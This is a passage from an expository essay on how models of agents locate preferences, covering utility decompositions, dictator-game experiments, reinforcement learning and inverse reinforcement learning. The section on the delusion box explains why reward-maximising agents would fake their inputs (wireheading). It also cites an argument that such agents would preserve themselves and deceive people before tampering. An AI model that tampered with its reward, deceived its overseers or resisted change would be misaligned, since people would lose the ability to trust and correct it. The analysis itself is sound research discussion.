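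Nardo therefore treats a utility decomposition as something to discover rather than assume in the model, and requires it to hold only approximately. An agent without one might still follow another rule, such as accepting anything above a threshold. One optimiser can also have several decompositions. Nardo expects neural networks to start training as something other than utility maximisers and become maximisers gradually, so a theory of training would have to cover the stages in between, but gives no measurements to support this conjecture. Nardo also does not say how closely a decomposition has to hold, and the formal definition requires exact equality.

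### Someone still has to choose the outcomes

The number 13 depends on describing the outcomes as "paperclip", "human" and "nothing". If the robot's utility is allowed to depend on more than the object it gets, more optimisers count as maximisers.

| What the robot's utility may depend on | Optimisers that maximise some utility function |
|---|---|
| the object it gets | 13 |
| the object it gets and the branch it takes | 2,067 |
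| the contents of both branches and the branch it takes | 19,683 |

The always-left robot fails the test in the first row but passes in the second, because it could prefer being on the left. A robot that goes left when the two branches contain the same thing and right when they differ fails both, because its preferences would have to form a circle. It would have to prefer a paperclip on the left to a paperclip on the right, a paperclip on the right to a human on the left, a human on the left to a human on the right, and a human on the right to a paperclip on the left. Every robot passes in the last row, because no two corridors share an outcome and the observer can again write new payoffs for each corridor.

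The commenter who defended finite utilities also complained that most of the supposedly non-maximising behaviours in the essay maximise some utility function. The table shows that this is true for every optimiser if the outcome includes the whole corridor, but for very few if the outcome is only the object.

Nardo concedes in *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]* that whether an agent counts as consequentialist depends heavily on which physical consequences we track. This is a problem for Nardo's own choice of outcomes, which are complete configurations of everything the robot could affect. Such a configuration includes whatever the robot left behind in the other branch, so it falls under the last row of the table. With outcomes that detailed, watching the robot in all nine corridors could not show that it isn't a maximiser. An observer who wants a test has to decide beforehand which features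 of the world the robot might care about, and the preferences the observer finds will depend on that decision.

### Money and utility in laboratory games

Experimental economists had met the same problem with human subjects. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, argues that when experimenters claimed to have refuted game-theoretic predictions, they had usually refuted only the combination of those predictions and a guess about what their subjects wanted.

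Weibull separates a *game protocol* from a game. The protocol specifies who can do what and when, and the material consequences, usually sums of money, of each possible play. It resembles Gibbard's game form. A game adds the players' preferences to the protocol. In the notation used for the robot, the protocol includes the outcome map f, and the game also includes v. Experimenters control the protocol and explain it carefully to their subjects, but usually make little effort to find out the subjects' preferences.

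His main example is a small version of the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. The proposer can offer an even split, which takes effect at once, or 90% for the proposer and 10% for the responder. The responder can accept the uneven split or reject it, in which case both get nothing. If both players want only money for themselves, then in the only subgame perfect equilibrium the proposer foresees that the responder will accept 10% and offers it.

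In experiments with ultimatum bargaining, many proposers offered much more and many responders turned down small shares. Researchers first took this as evidence against subgame perfection. But Weibull points out that the prediction rests on five assumptions:

- The responder prefers accepting 10% to rejecting it.
- The responder acts on that preference.
- The proposer knows both of these things.
- The proposer prefers an accepted uneven split to an even one.
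- The proposer acts on this preference and knowledge.

The results show only that at least one assumption is false, and for many responders it is the first. If a responder would rather reject 10% than accept it, and the proposer knows this and would rather have half than nothing, the theory predicts an even split, so the same offer then supports subgame perfection. Each player can rank the three possible plays in six ways without ties, so the same protocol could be any of 36 games.

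Weibull defines players' preferences over whole plays rather than over sums of money, because two plays can end with the same money and differ in how the players got there. He cites experiments by Falk and colleagues in which responders' willingness to reject an offer depended on what else the proposer could have offered. A responder may find ten per cent insulting if the proposer could have offered half, but acceptable if the only alternative was to offer nothing.

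Weibull's remedy is to ask subjects to rank the plays before testing how they play. People who expect to play one another might misstate their rankings to gain an advantage, so he suggests that they play against programs that act on the other subjects' stated preferences. Their rankings might also depend on each other, for instance if one player wants to be generous only towards a generous partner. The experimenter could then make the rankings public and ask again until nobody changes theirs, although the rankings might never settle. Weibull reports no such experiments in the paper.

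The proposal also suggests an answer to Nardo's doubt about a utility function that its owner does not maximise. Weibull notes that no human knows how to play chess optimally from every position, though we may presume that players want to win. We have evidence of this wish apart from the quality of their moves, such as what they say and how they react to losing. So a modeller who includes preferences in the task can also measure them independently of choices, if other evidence is available.

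### Changing the price of giving

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, also used only choices, but varied the outcome map for the same people. They started from the *dictator game*, in which one person decides how to divide money with an anonymous other, who has no say. Their 176 subjects, volunteers from economics courses, divided 40 to 100 tokens. Each token was worth one to four points, depending on the problem and on whether the subject kept it or passed it on, and each point was worth ten cents.

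The price of giving (the number of points a subject gave up for each point the other person received) therefore varied from 0.25 to 4. In four sessions each subject faced eight such problems, and in a fifth session each faced eleven. The experimenters chose one of each subject's decisions at random and paid it out. An option here is a number of tokens to pass, and an outcome is a pair of sums, one for each person. Each problem is a different outcome map.

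GARP is the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Someone who chooses A when B was affordable directly reveals that A is at least as good for them as B. A chain of such choices can reveal this indirectly. If a person's choices reveal that A is at least as good as B, GARP forbids them from ever choosing B when A would have cost less than the whole budget. Economists have proved that, with linear budgets like these, choices satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, convex utility function that rises with both sums could have produced them.

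Two of the actual problems show how a subject could fail. In one, each of 40 tokens was worth three points if kept and one if passed. In the other, these values were reversed. Suppose a subject keeps 5 tokens in the first problem, which gives the subject 15 points and the other person 35. In the second problem the subject keeps 35 tokens, which gives the subject 35 points and the other person 15. In each problem, the subject could have produced the result chosen in the other with about 27 tokens, leaving 13 to give one or both people more points. No utility function of this kind allows both choices. Because of the leftover tokens, indifference between the two results can't explain the subject's choices, as it could the robot's single choices.

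Eighteen of the 176 subjects violated the axiom, most of them only slightly. Andreoni and Miller measured the violations with an index of how far every budget would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. The index is 1 if an arbitrarily small change is enough, and about 0.67 for the subject just described. Only three people scored below 0.95, the threshold Andreoni and Miller adopted, and the lowest score was 0.83. The index gives one possible meaning to Nardo's "approximately", though the threshold is a convention.

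Most of the real subjects passed, but that would mean little if the test were easy. Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 subjects who chose at random, and 78.1% of them violated the axioms with eight problems and 94.7% with eleven. When they instead drew each simulated choice from those that real subjects had made on the same problem, 76.4% and 85.7% violated the axioms.

The subjects were consistent but had different preferences. Forty always kept everything. Another 25 always gave both people the same amount, and 11 always gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them, which maximises the total. The rest didn't follow any of these three patterns exactly, so Andreoni and Miller sorted them by which one they most resembled.

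The 11 who maximised the total show why one environment is not enough to identify someone's goal. When a token was worth the same to both people, any division produced the same total, so their goal did not determine how they divided the tokens. Six of them kept everything in those problems and three split the tokens evenly. An observer who ran only a standard dictator game, where a token is always worth the same to both people, would have taken the six for selfish and the three for egalitarian.

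Andreoni and Miller also checked the assumption that people want more money for both parties. In the fifth session, 34 subjects faced fixed divisions of tokens and chose how much each token would be worth, from nothing to ten cents. A subject with 10 tokens to the other person's 130 could reduce the inequality only by making both of them poorer. Eight subjects (23%) lowered the value in at least one problem, mostly when they had fewer tokens. Only four of the eight made a set of choices that some convex utility function could still explain. The main test thus succeeded partly because of which outcome maps the experimenters had included.

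A utility function estimated in one set of environments should also predict choices in others. In an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Miller, subjects cooperated in about 20% of their prisoner's dilemma games, and the preferences estimated from the token problems predicted a rate between 6.25% and 22.4%. The predictions were also close to average giving in several other dictator games. But Andreoni and Miller left out two well-known studies with stricter anonymity, in which people gave 9.2% and 15% of the money, compared with 23% in Andreoni and Miller's own equal-price problems. They thought this procedure changed the environment too much for a fair comparison, which suggests that people respond to more than the two sums of money.

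### Adding an option to take

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, changed the menu of options instead of the price. Both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5. In the baseline game, the dictator could transfer any part of the extra $5 in steps of 50 cents. In two other treatments, the dictator could also take money from the other player, up to $1 in one and up to $5 in the other. The last treatment had the same options as the $5 version, but both players had first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity.

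| Treatment | Dictators | Share who gave something | Mean transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| giving only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| may take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| may take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| may take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Adding the option to take one dollar halved the share of people who gave. List concludes that the standard models of social preferences cannot explain this, since they imply that the added option should not have had this effect. That is right if preferences are convex, as in Andreoni and Miller's test, because someone who would rather give a dollar than give nothing should then not prefer taking a dollar to either.

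The evidence against utility functions in general is weaker. If people maximise a fixed utility function over the final sums, then, leaving ties aside, adding an option may lead some of them to choose it but cannot make anyone switch from one old option to another. The share who transfer exactly nothing should therefore not rise when taking becomes possible. In the baseline, 7 of 24 dictators (29%) transferred nothing. When dictators could also take a dollar, List's averages imply that about 20 of 46 (43%) transferred nothing and about 10 took the dollar. With groups this small, the difference between the shares transferring nothing could easily be due to chance.

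The treatment with earned money is a cleaner test, although List's abstract and discussion emphasise the menu more. It offered the same transfers and final sums as the other $5 treatment, so any utility function over those sums predicts the same behaviour in both. Yet 66% of the dictators with earned money neither gave nor took, and only 13 of 47 took anything. The median dictator took $4.50 when the money was a gift from the experimenter, so the dictators cared about something besides the final sums.

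List used different people in each treatment, so he never saw one person make inconsistent choices. His results concern the distribution of choices in a population, whereas Andreoni and Miller could test each subject separately.

Other experimenters have found the same effect of the menu. Drouvelis (2023), in *Dictator giving and taking*, reports that 165 dictators in Botswana gave significantly less when they could also take. Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, found in a Czech laboratory that the option to take lowered the share of givers from 64% to 42% (p = 0.057), and cite an earlier replication by Cappelen and colleagues in which the share fell from 74% to 34%. When recipients in the Czech experiment had chosen to enter the game, the share fell only from 50% to 43%. Abraham and Krčál suggest that this version gives a more stable measure of altruism,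 but the difference between the two falls was not significant in their regression. The recipient's identity also matters. *On the interpretation of giving in dictator games when the recipient is a charity* reports that dictators gave less to an anonymous partner when they could also take, but not to a charity. The most common gift to the charity was the entire endowment.

These effects differ from the context-dependence of the driver who chose the beach with the most routes, because the driver's attainable outcomes stayed the same. But a modeller can respond in the same way, by adding something to the outcome. List suggests that the menu changes the social norm. Giving nothing is the most selfish act available when dictators can only give, but it looks fairly decent when they can also take.

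We could therefore define the outcome as the two sums and whether the dictator chose the most selfish option on the menu. One utility function over these outcomes could apply to every treatment and could still be wrong. For example, if some people will pay a fixed amount to avoid the most selfish option, a longer menu should not change how many choose it. Abraham and Krčál's figures fit this prediction fairly well, since 36% chose the most selfish transfer when they could only give and 32% when they could also take. But the same utility function cannot explain why List's dictators took less when the money was earned, because the menu was identical. The outcome would also have to include where the money came from. If it included everything about the treatment, each treatment would have its own outcomes, and no difference in behaviour between treatments could count against maximisation.

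## Reinforcement learning and universal agents: reward from the environment or utility in the agent

Experimental economists set the sums of money but must find out what their subjects want. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the designer also supplies the preferences. The program receives a number at every step, the *reward*, and the designer intends it to collect as much reward as possible over time. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat the reward as coming from the program's environment. Other theorists give the agent a utility function of its own. Agents of both kinds can make the same choices as long as neither can interfere with its own inputs.

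### A robot that collects cans

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of states, actions, and a function p(s′, r | s, a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ and reward r. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects future states and rewards. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of the rewards, often with later ones discounted.

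We can describe an MDP in the terms used for the robot at the fork. The options are policies, and a policy's payoff is its expected return. The transition probabilities replace the outcome map f, and the rewards replace the utility function v. Because p combines the two, preferences in an MDP are part of the task.

The textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it, and the robot receives a reward of −3.

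Suppose a step of searching yields two cans on average and a step of waiting yields one. Each step of searching has a 20% chance of taking the battery from high to low, or from low to flat, and the robot collects nothing on the step when the battery goes flat. A robot that always searches when its battery is high has two sensible policies for when it is low.

| On a low battery | Steps per cycle | Cans per cycle | Rescues per cycle | Reward per step if a rescue costs 3 | Reward per step if a rescue costs 1 |
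|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recharge | 6 | 10 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| keep searching | 10 | 18 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.70 |

The robot should recharge if the reward for needing a rescue is −3 and keep searching if it is −1. The office, the cans and the battery are the same in both cases, but the MDPs are different because the rewards are part of the dynamics function p.

### Where the agent ends

Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, including a robot's motors and sensors or an animal's muscles and skeleton. This boundary does not depend on what the agent knows. An agent may know exactly how its actions lead to rewards and still find the task hard, just as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube works without being able to solve it. Even if the reward is computed inside the robot's body, Sutton and Barto always treat that computation as external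 to the agent, because it defines the agent's task and so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily.

The designer then has to choose rewards that express the goal. Sutton and Barto recommend rewarding a chess program only for winning. If it also earned rewards for capturing pieces, it might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, argue that the usual diagram, in which a "critic" in the outside world gives the agent rewards, is seriously misleading for animals. An animal's reward signals come from its own body, for example its dopamine system. They therefore divide the environment into external and internal parts, and put the critic in the internal part. The organism consists of this internal environment and the learning agent.

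Singh, Lewis and colleagues acknowledge in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the change does not materially alter the mathematics. But it shows that "in the environment" can have two meanings. Two animals in the same field can have different reward functions, and so face different MDPs, because of differences inside their bodies. In the model, their preferences are then part of the task, though a biologist would locate them in the organism.

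The 2009 paper also examines which reward function evolution would favour. In one experiment, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a reward to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, although water contributed nothing to fitness directly. The penalty also had to be small, because some animals with a stronger aversion to thirst rarely went thirsty but ate too little.

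An observer who correctly inferred this animal's reward function would find that the animal avoids thirst for its own sake. That would be true of the reward function, but not of the fitness function the experimenters used to select it. A reward that differs from fitness is useful only because the animal learns imperfectly. If the animal could plan perfectly for lifetime fitness, it would drink whenever it needed to, and no other reward could make it fitter.

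### Intelligence as performance across environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) go further in separating the goal from the agent. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and want a measure of it that works for any machine. Building a goal into the agent would limit it to that goal, and explaining a goal in words would require the agent to understand language. So they use rewards, as people do when training a dog. The agent always tries to maximise reward, and the tester decides what produces it.

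The agent and the environment take turns. The environment produces an observation and a reward, the agent acts, and so on. An agent π gives the probability of each action after any history of this kind, and an environment μ gives the probability of each observation and reward. Neither has to be Markov. Legg and Hutter write V(π, μ) for the total reward that π can expect in μ, and admit only computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The agent's *universal intelligence* is

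Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all these environments

K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each additional bit halves an environment's weight. No general method can compute K, so testers could only approximate Υ. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier and which is also not computable. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

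The formula has no separate term for the goal. Legg and Hutter write that fully defining the environment is enough to test an agent in any given way, so one physical world with two goals counts as two environments. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins money for a correct guess. If a second version paid for wrong guesses instead, the coins would behave the same way, but the sum would count the two versions separately.

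The table shows three players' expected totals if round k pays 2^(−k), which keeps the total within 1.

| Player | Correct guesses pay | Wrong guesses pay | Both versions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| always guesses one head | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| always guesses no heads | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| guesses one head, then uses the first result to work out which guesses pay | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.125 |

Exactly one of the two versions gives a reward in any round, so a player that ignores the rewards always gets 1 in total across the pair. This is true even of a player that is very good at pursuing a fixed goal of its own, such as guessing correctly for its own sake. To do better, a player has to learn its goal from the rewards. Υ therefore measures how well an agent pursues whatever goal the rewards define, and an agent that always pursues its own goal scores well only where the rewards happen to match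 that goal. Legg and Hutter note that the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it can only play chess.

### Agents with a utility function over histories

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, generalise AIXI by replacing the reward with a utility function u, which assigns a number to every history h of actions and observations. The agent also has a prior ρ, which says how probable it considers each possible environment. It works out the value of an action a by averaging over the observations o that might follow:

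v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) v(hao), summed over o

v(h) = w u(h) + the highest v(ha) for any action a

The weight w determines how much utility counts at each future time. The agent takes the action with the highest value. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in u and w.

- The reinforcement-learning agent's utility is the latest reward, which is part of its latest observation.
- The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations meet some condition, and prefers to get it early.
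- The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it predicts its next observation correctly.
- The knowledge-seeking agent has u(h) = −ρ(h), so its utility is higher when its history has ruled out more of the environments it considered possible.

The reinforcement-learning agent, like the others, has its own utility function. A reward signal is a physical quantity, such as a voltage or a number in a computer's memory, so we can include it in the description of the outcome. The agent then has preferences over signals, and these preferences are in the optimiser.

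*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) discusses the work of Ring and Orseau and of Daniel Dewey, who uses the name *observation-utility maximiser* for an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function over its interaction history. Every deterministic agent fits this description. Let u be 1 if every action in the history is the one the agent would have taken, and 0 otherwise. The agent then maximises u by doing what it would have done anyway. As with the robot whose outcomes included the whole corridor, the claim that an agent maximises utility becomes testable only if we restrict what u may depend on. We could let u depend only on the reward, only on the observations, or only on the state of the world. An agent that can alter its own observations may act very differently under each restriction.

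### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *delusion box* is any mechanism that lets an agent change its inputs before they reach it. They divide the world into an inner environment and the box. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program d for the box. The box applies d to the inner environment's observation o_e, and the agent receives the result, o = d(o_e). At first d leaves observations unchanged.

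The reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability that it assigns to having such a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using it. It can expect at least P per step from trying the box. Without trying it, the agent can expect at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if we assume the maximum reward whenever there is no box. The first quantity is larger when

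P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will therefore use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for P to be as high as necessary.

The goal-seeking agent uses the box to satisfy its goal sooner, because its utility halves with each step of delay. If three observations are enough to satisfy the goal, but achieving it in the inner environment takes ten steps, then faking the observations is worthwhile once P is above 2^(3−10), or 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent has no use for the box, because it returns only what the agent programmed it to return and blocks observations that could have ruled out more environments.

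Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent applies only to an idealised version that knows its true environment when it plans, and they conclude only that this agent will not use the box consistently. The wiki entry *Delusion Box* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

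Sutton and Barto put the reward computation on the environment's side of the agent's boundary because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily, but an agent with the box can. By their definition, such a setup is no longer a proper reinforcement-learning task. That doesn't help the designer, because a robot might discover how to reach its reward circuit long after the designer drew the boundary.

### Two robots that agree until the box arrives

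The paperclip-first robot at the fork, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, shows why agents that behave alike without the box behave differently with it. Suppose a second robot cares only about a sensor signal, which is 1 for a paperclip, 0.5 for a human and 0 for nothing. The signal is always half the first robot's utility, so the two robots make the same choices in all nine corridors.

Now we add a third option, a delusion box that sets the signal to 1 and produces nothing else.

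| Left / right | Robot that wants paperclips may choose | Robot that wants the signal may choose |
|---|---|---|
| paperclip / human | left | left or box |
| human / nothing | left | box |
| nothing / nothing | left, right or box | box |

Before the box was introduced, the objects and the signals always changed together, so an observer could have watched all nine corridors without learning whether the robot wanted the objects or the signals. The experimenter has to separate the two, much as Andreoni and Miller separated motives by changing the price of giving. In the second corridor, an observer can tell which robot it is from a single choice. In the first, the observer can tell only if the robot chooses the box, since both robots might go left.

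*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) expresses the difference in symbols. (This kind of self-deception is called *wireheading* after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate their own brains through a wire.) A person with utility function u\* observes the state s and produces an inner reward u\*(s). The agent receives only r = d(u\*(s)), where the delusion function d depends on the state. While d leaves its input unchanged, maximising r is the same as maximising u\*. If the agent reaches a state in which d always returns 1, r no longer depends on u\*.

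### When different rewards lead to the same behaviour

The box can also remove differences between agents. Ring and Orseau consider a case in which the environment can rewrite the agent's program, so that the agent either keeps its original program or becomes a "simpleton" that always sets the box to report a reward of 0. The box can change the reward while letting other information through, so the agent can still see its surroundings.

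An optimal reinforcement-learning agent in this situation sets its reward to 1 and keeps it there. It receives 1 at every step when its program is intact and 0 otherwise. Ring and Orseau compare it with a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 when its program is unchanged and 0 otherwise. The two utility functions have the same values, so the optimal agents behave identically.

The original reward function therefore no longer affects the agent's behaviour. A robot that once earned rewards for making paperclips and one that once earned them for making humans happy would both protect their programs and do nothing else of interest, so an observer who met them only at this stage could not work out what either designer had wanted.

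The prediction-seeking agent also tries to survive, but it has to replace all its observations with predictable ones, so it cannot see approaching threats. If it looks at the inner environment to protect itself, it makes prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent has to survive to learn, but survival alone gives it no utility. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the most suitable of the four designs for a general AI, but this follows only if the designer wants an agent that gathers knowledge. Hibbard objects that the agent's utility function is very specialised, whereas designers need a method that works for many goals.

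*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that tampering with the reward is rational for any agent that seeks to maximise it. The paper adds that an agent which foresees a chance to tamper later has a reason to preserve itself and deceive people now, since tampering may yield far more reward than it could get otherwise. If so, good behaviour before that chance arises would be weak evidence that an agent shares its designers' goals. The argument applies only to agents that maximise reward, and trained policies may pursue something else.

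### Utility computed on a learned model

Hibbard's remedy is to define utility over the state of the world as the agent understands it, rather than over its observations. First the agent looks for the most probable model of its environment given its history h:

λ(h) = the program q with the highest P(h | q) × ρ(q)

The prior ρ(q) halves with each additional bit of program length. Hibbard considers a program that produces the observation 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. It produces the sequence 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that models a fair coin gives the same sequence a probability of 0.125, so the agent would choose it instead if it were one bit shorter.

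Next, the agent uses the model to estimate what it cannot observe directly. Let z be a possible history of the model's internal states, such as where each paperclip has been. The utility of h is an average over these possibilities:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z), summed over z, where q = λ(h)

Suppose the paperclip robot thinks there is a 30% chance that its bin contains a paperclip, and it assigns a value of 1 to having one there. If it programs the box to display a full bin, its history records both that action and the resulting image. Under a good model, the box explains the image, so the probability stays at 30% and the robot gains nothing. If the robot instead goes to the left branch and picks up a paperclip, the probability may rise to 95%. Hibbard gives a similar example from his own life. He wants his dogs to be happy and believes they are resting in the kitchen, although he can't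 see or hear them. He does not update his beliefs about the real world when he watches a film.

This agent puts preferences in the optimiser and learns the outcome map from experience. The drawback is that the designer must specify what a paperclip is before the agent has a model that contains any. Hibbard suggests supplying descriptions, images or other specifications, which the agent matches to structures in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or has to keep searching. He concedes that the method would not work in arbitrary environments but thinks it should in the physical world, where designers know something about what the agent will find.

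Hibbard shows that the method avoids self-delusion in two examples, but does not prove this for a broad class of agents. The method also depends on an accurate model, since a robot that mistakenly attributes the image of a full bin to real paperclips would still use the box. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a page on his website, Hibbard replies that an inaccurate model causes much simpler failures. His example is someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This is a reasonable defence against ordinary errors, but an agent that believes the box's false image has no reason to correct its model.

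### The reward hypothesis

Sutton and Barto's chapter also states the *reward hypothesis* that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal that the agent receives. Whether this is true depends partly on what can determine the signal. In an MDP, the expected reward can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier that the current state leaves out.

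Some simple goals do not fit this restriction. Suppose that a robot alternates between two rooms, each with a red button and a blue button, and presses one button per visit. Its owner wants it to press the same colour in both rooms and does not mind which. The state is the room the robot is in, so a policy that doesn't randomise consists of one colour for each room. Because the robot visits the rooms in a fixed order, the return of any policy is a term for the first room's button plus a term for the second room's. Therefore

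return(red, red) + return(blue, blue) = return(red, blue) + return(blue, red)

If both policies the owner accepts scored higher than both the owner rejects, the left side would be larger than the right, so no reward function of this kind can express the owner's goal. But if the state also includes the colour of the last button, a reward of 1 for each match expresses the goal. Adding the judges' own votes to the outcome had the same effect in the voting contest.

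A more general approach starts with preferences over lotteries whose prizes are whole histories. If these preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, a utility function U over histories represents them. For finite histories, we can always turn U into rewards by setting each step's reward to the change in U at that step. These rewards add up to the total change in U, but each may depend on the entire history so far.

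For a reward that depends only on the current step, we need a further condition, that what has already happened does not affect the agent's preferences about what comes next, given the current state. Let t be a step that leads to some state, and h a possible continuation from there. Under this condition, the utility of t followed by h and the utility of h alone represent the same preferences over lotteries of continuations. Two such utility functions can differ only by a positive affine transformation, so

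U(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) U(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a positive discount on everything after it. The owner of the button-pressing robot violates the condition if the state is only the room, because the owner wants the robot's next press to be the same colour as its last.

This derivation does not require the discount to be the same at every step. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) develops a framework where the discount can depend on the state and action and can exceed 1, as long as there is discounting in the long run. A plain sum of rewards, as in the textbook's wording of the hypothesis, requires γ(t) = 1 at every step, so it covers fewer preferences than the conditions allow.

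Other goals violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions themselves. A designer might want a robot never to accept any additional risk to a human, no matter how many paperclips it would gain. This preference violates continuity, so maximising expected utility cannot reproduce it exactly, whatever the utility function. A very large penalty for harming a human would come close, but the robot would still accept some tiny risk for enough paperclips.

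In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call the reward hypothesis one of three dogmas that have shaped the field. The other two are treating learning as finding the solution to a task, rather than as adaptation, and the "environment spotlight", a tendency to model environments rather than agents. Their criticism of the spotlight resembles Nardo's complaint about models that contain the same maximiser for every agent. The spotlight also matters for the reward hypothesis, because continuity and indifference to the past are properties of someone's preferences, and a researcher who models only the environment cannot check whether they hold.

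The conditions guarantee only that numbers r(t) exist, whereas the hypothesis refers to a signal that the agent *receives*. A theorist can calculate r(t) from the preferences without building anything. If an engineer then builds a sensor that outputs these numbers and a robot that maximises the sensor's readings, the robot's preferences are over the readings. The robot will use a delusion box if it finds one, even if every number the engineer chose was correct.

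## Inferring a reward function when the optimiser is assumed

The designer of a reinforcement-learning system chooses a reward function and lets the system find a policy. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer sees the policy and tries to infer the reward function. Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it back to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the costs it minimises.

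The standard version treats preferences as part of the task. The observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount, and assumes that the agent maximises its expected return. Only the reward is unknown. For the robot at the fork, the observer knows f and argmax and looks for v. The reward is hard to identify even if the agent plans perfectly, and an agent that plans badly would mislead the observer in further ways.

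How much this matters depends on why someone is inferring the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an engineer who only wants to copy an agent doesn't need its true reward, whereas someone who wants to understand its motives does. Cao and colleagues give prediction as another reason to want the true reward. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules will fail.

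### When a policy is optimal for a reward

In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave an exact test of whether a reward makes an observed policy optimal. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it, a policy π is optimal for a reward R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for a step spent in each state, and γ is the discount, between 0 and 1. Each row of the matrix P_π gives the probabilities of the next state when the agent follows π from one state, and P_a does the same for action a. I is the identity matrix. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R equals R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …, which is the expected return from each state under π. If we call it V, the condition becomes P_πV ≥ P_aV in every state. This means the agent cannot reach better states on average by taking action a once and then returning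 to π. Checking single departures is enough, because if none of them helps, a longer series of departures doesn't help either.

The all-zero reward always passes, because if R is zero everywhere, so is V, and both sides of the inequality are zero for any policy. Any other constant reward passes too, because V is then the same in every state. The same problem arose with the robot in the corridors, where one choice per corridor could never rule out indifference among all three outcomes. Adding more environments does not solve it. An observer could reject the zero reward only by learning that the agent would refuse some action, and a single observed policy doesn't show that.

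Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use this result in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* to argue that deciding whether a system has a meaningful goal requires some further principle. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so. Amin and Singh require an inference method to succeed only when the true reward is not constant. An agent with a constant reward may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with a non-constant reward, so a method that always recognised constant rewards would sometimes mistake a non-constant reward for a constant one.

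### Two rooms with two doors

Suppose the robot's world has two rooms, one with paperclips and one with a human. In both rooms, the left door leads to the paperclip room and the right door leads to the human room, so one door in each room leads back into that room. The robot goes through one door per step, the discount factor is 0.5, and we see it take the left door every time.

If the agent starts with the paperclips, its return is R(P) + 0.5R(P) + 0.25R(P) + … = 2R(P). If it starts with the human, its return is R(H) + 0.5 × 2R(P) = R(H) + R(P). The policy is optimal if 2R(P) ≥ R(H) + R(P), which simplifies to R(P) ≥ R(H).

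| R(P) | R(H) | V(P) | V(H) | Is always going left optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 10 | 9 | 20 | 19 | yes |
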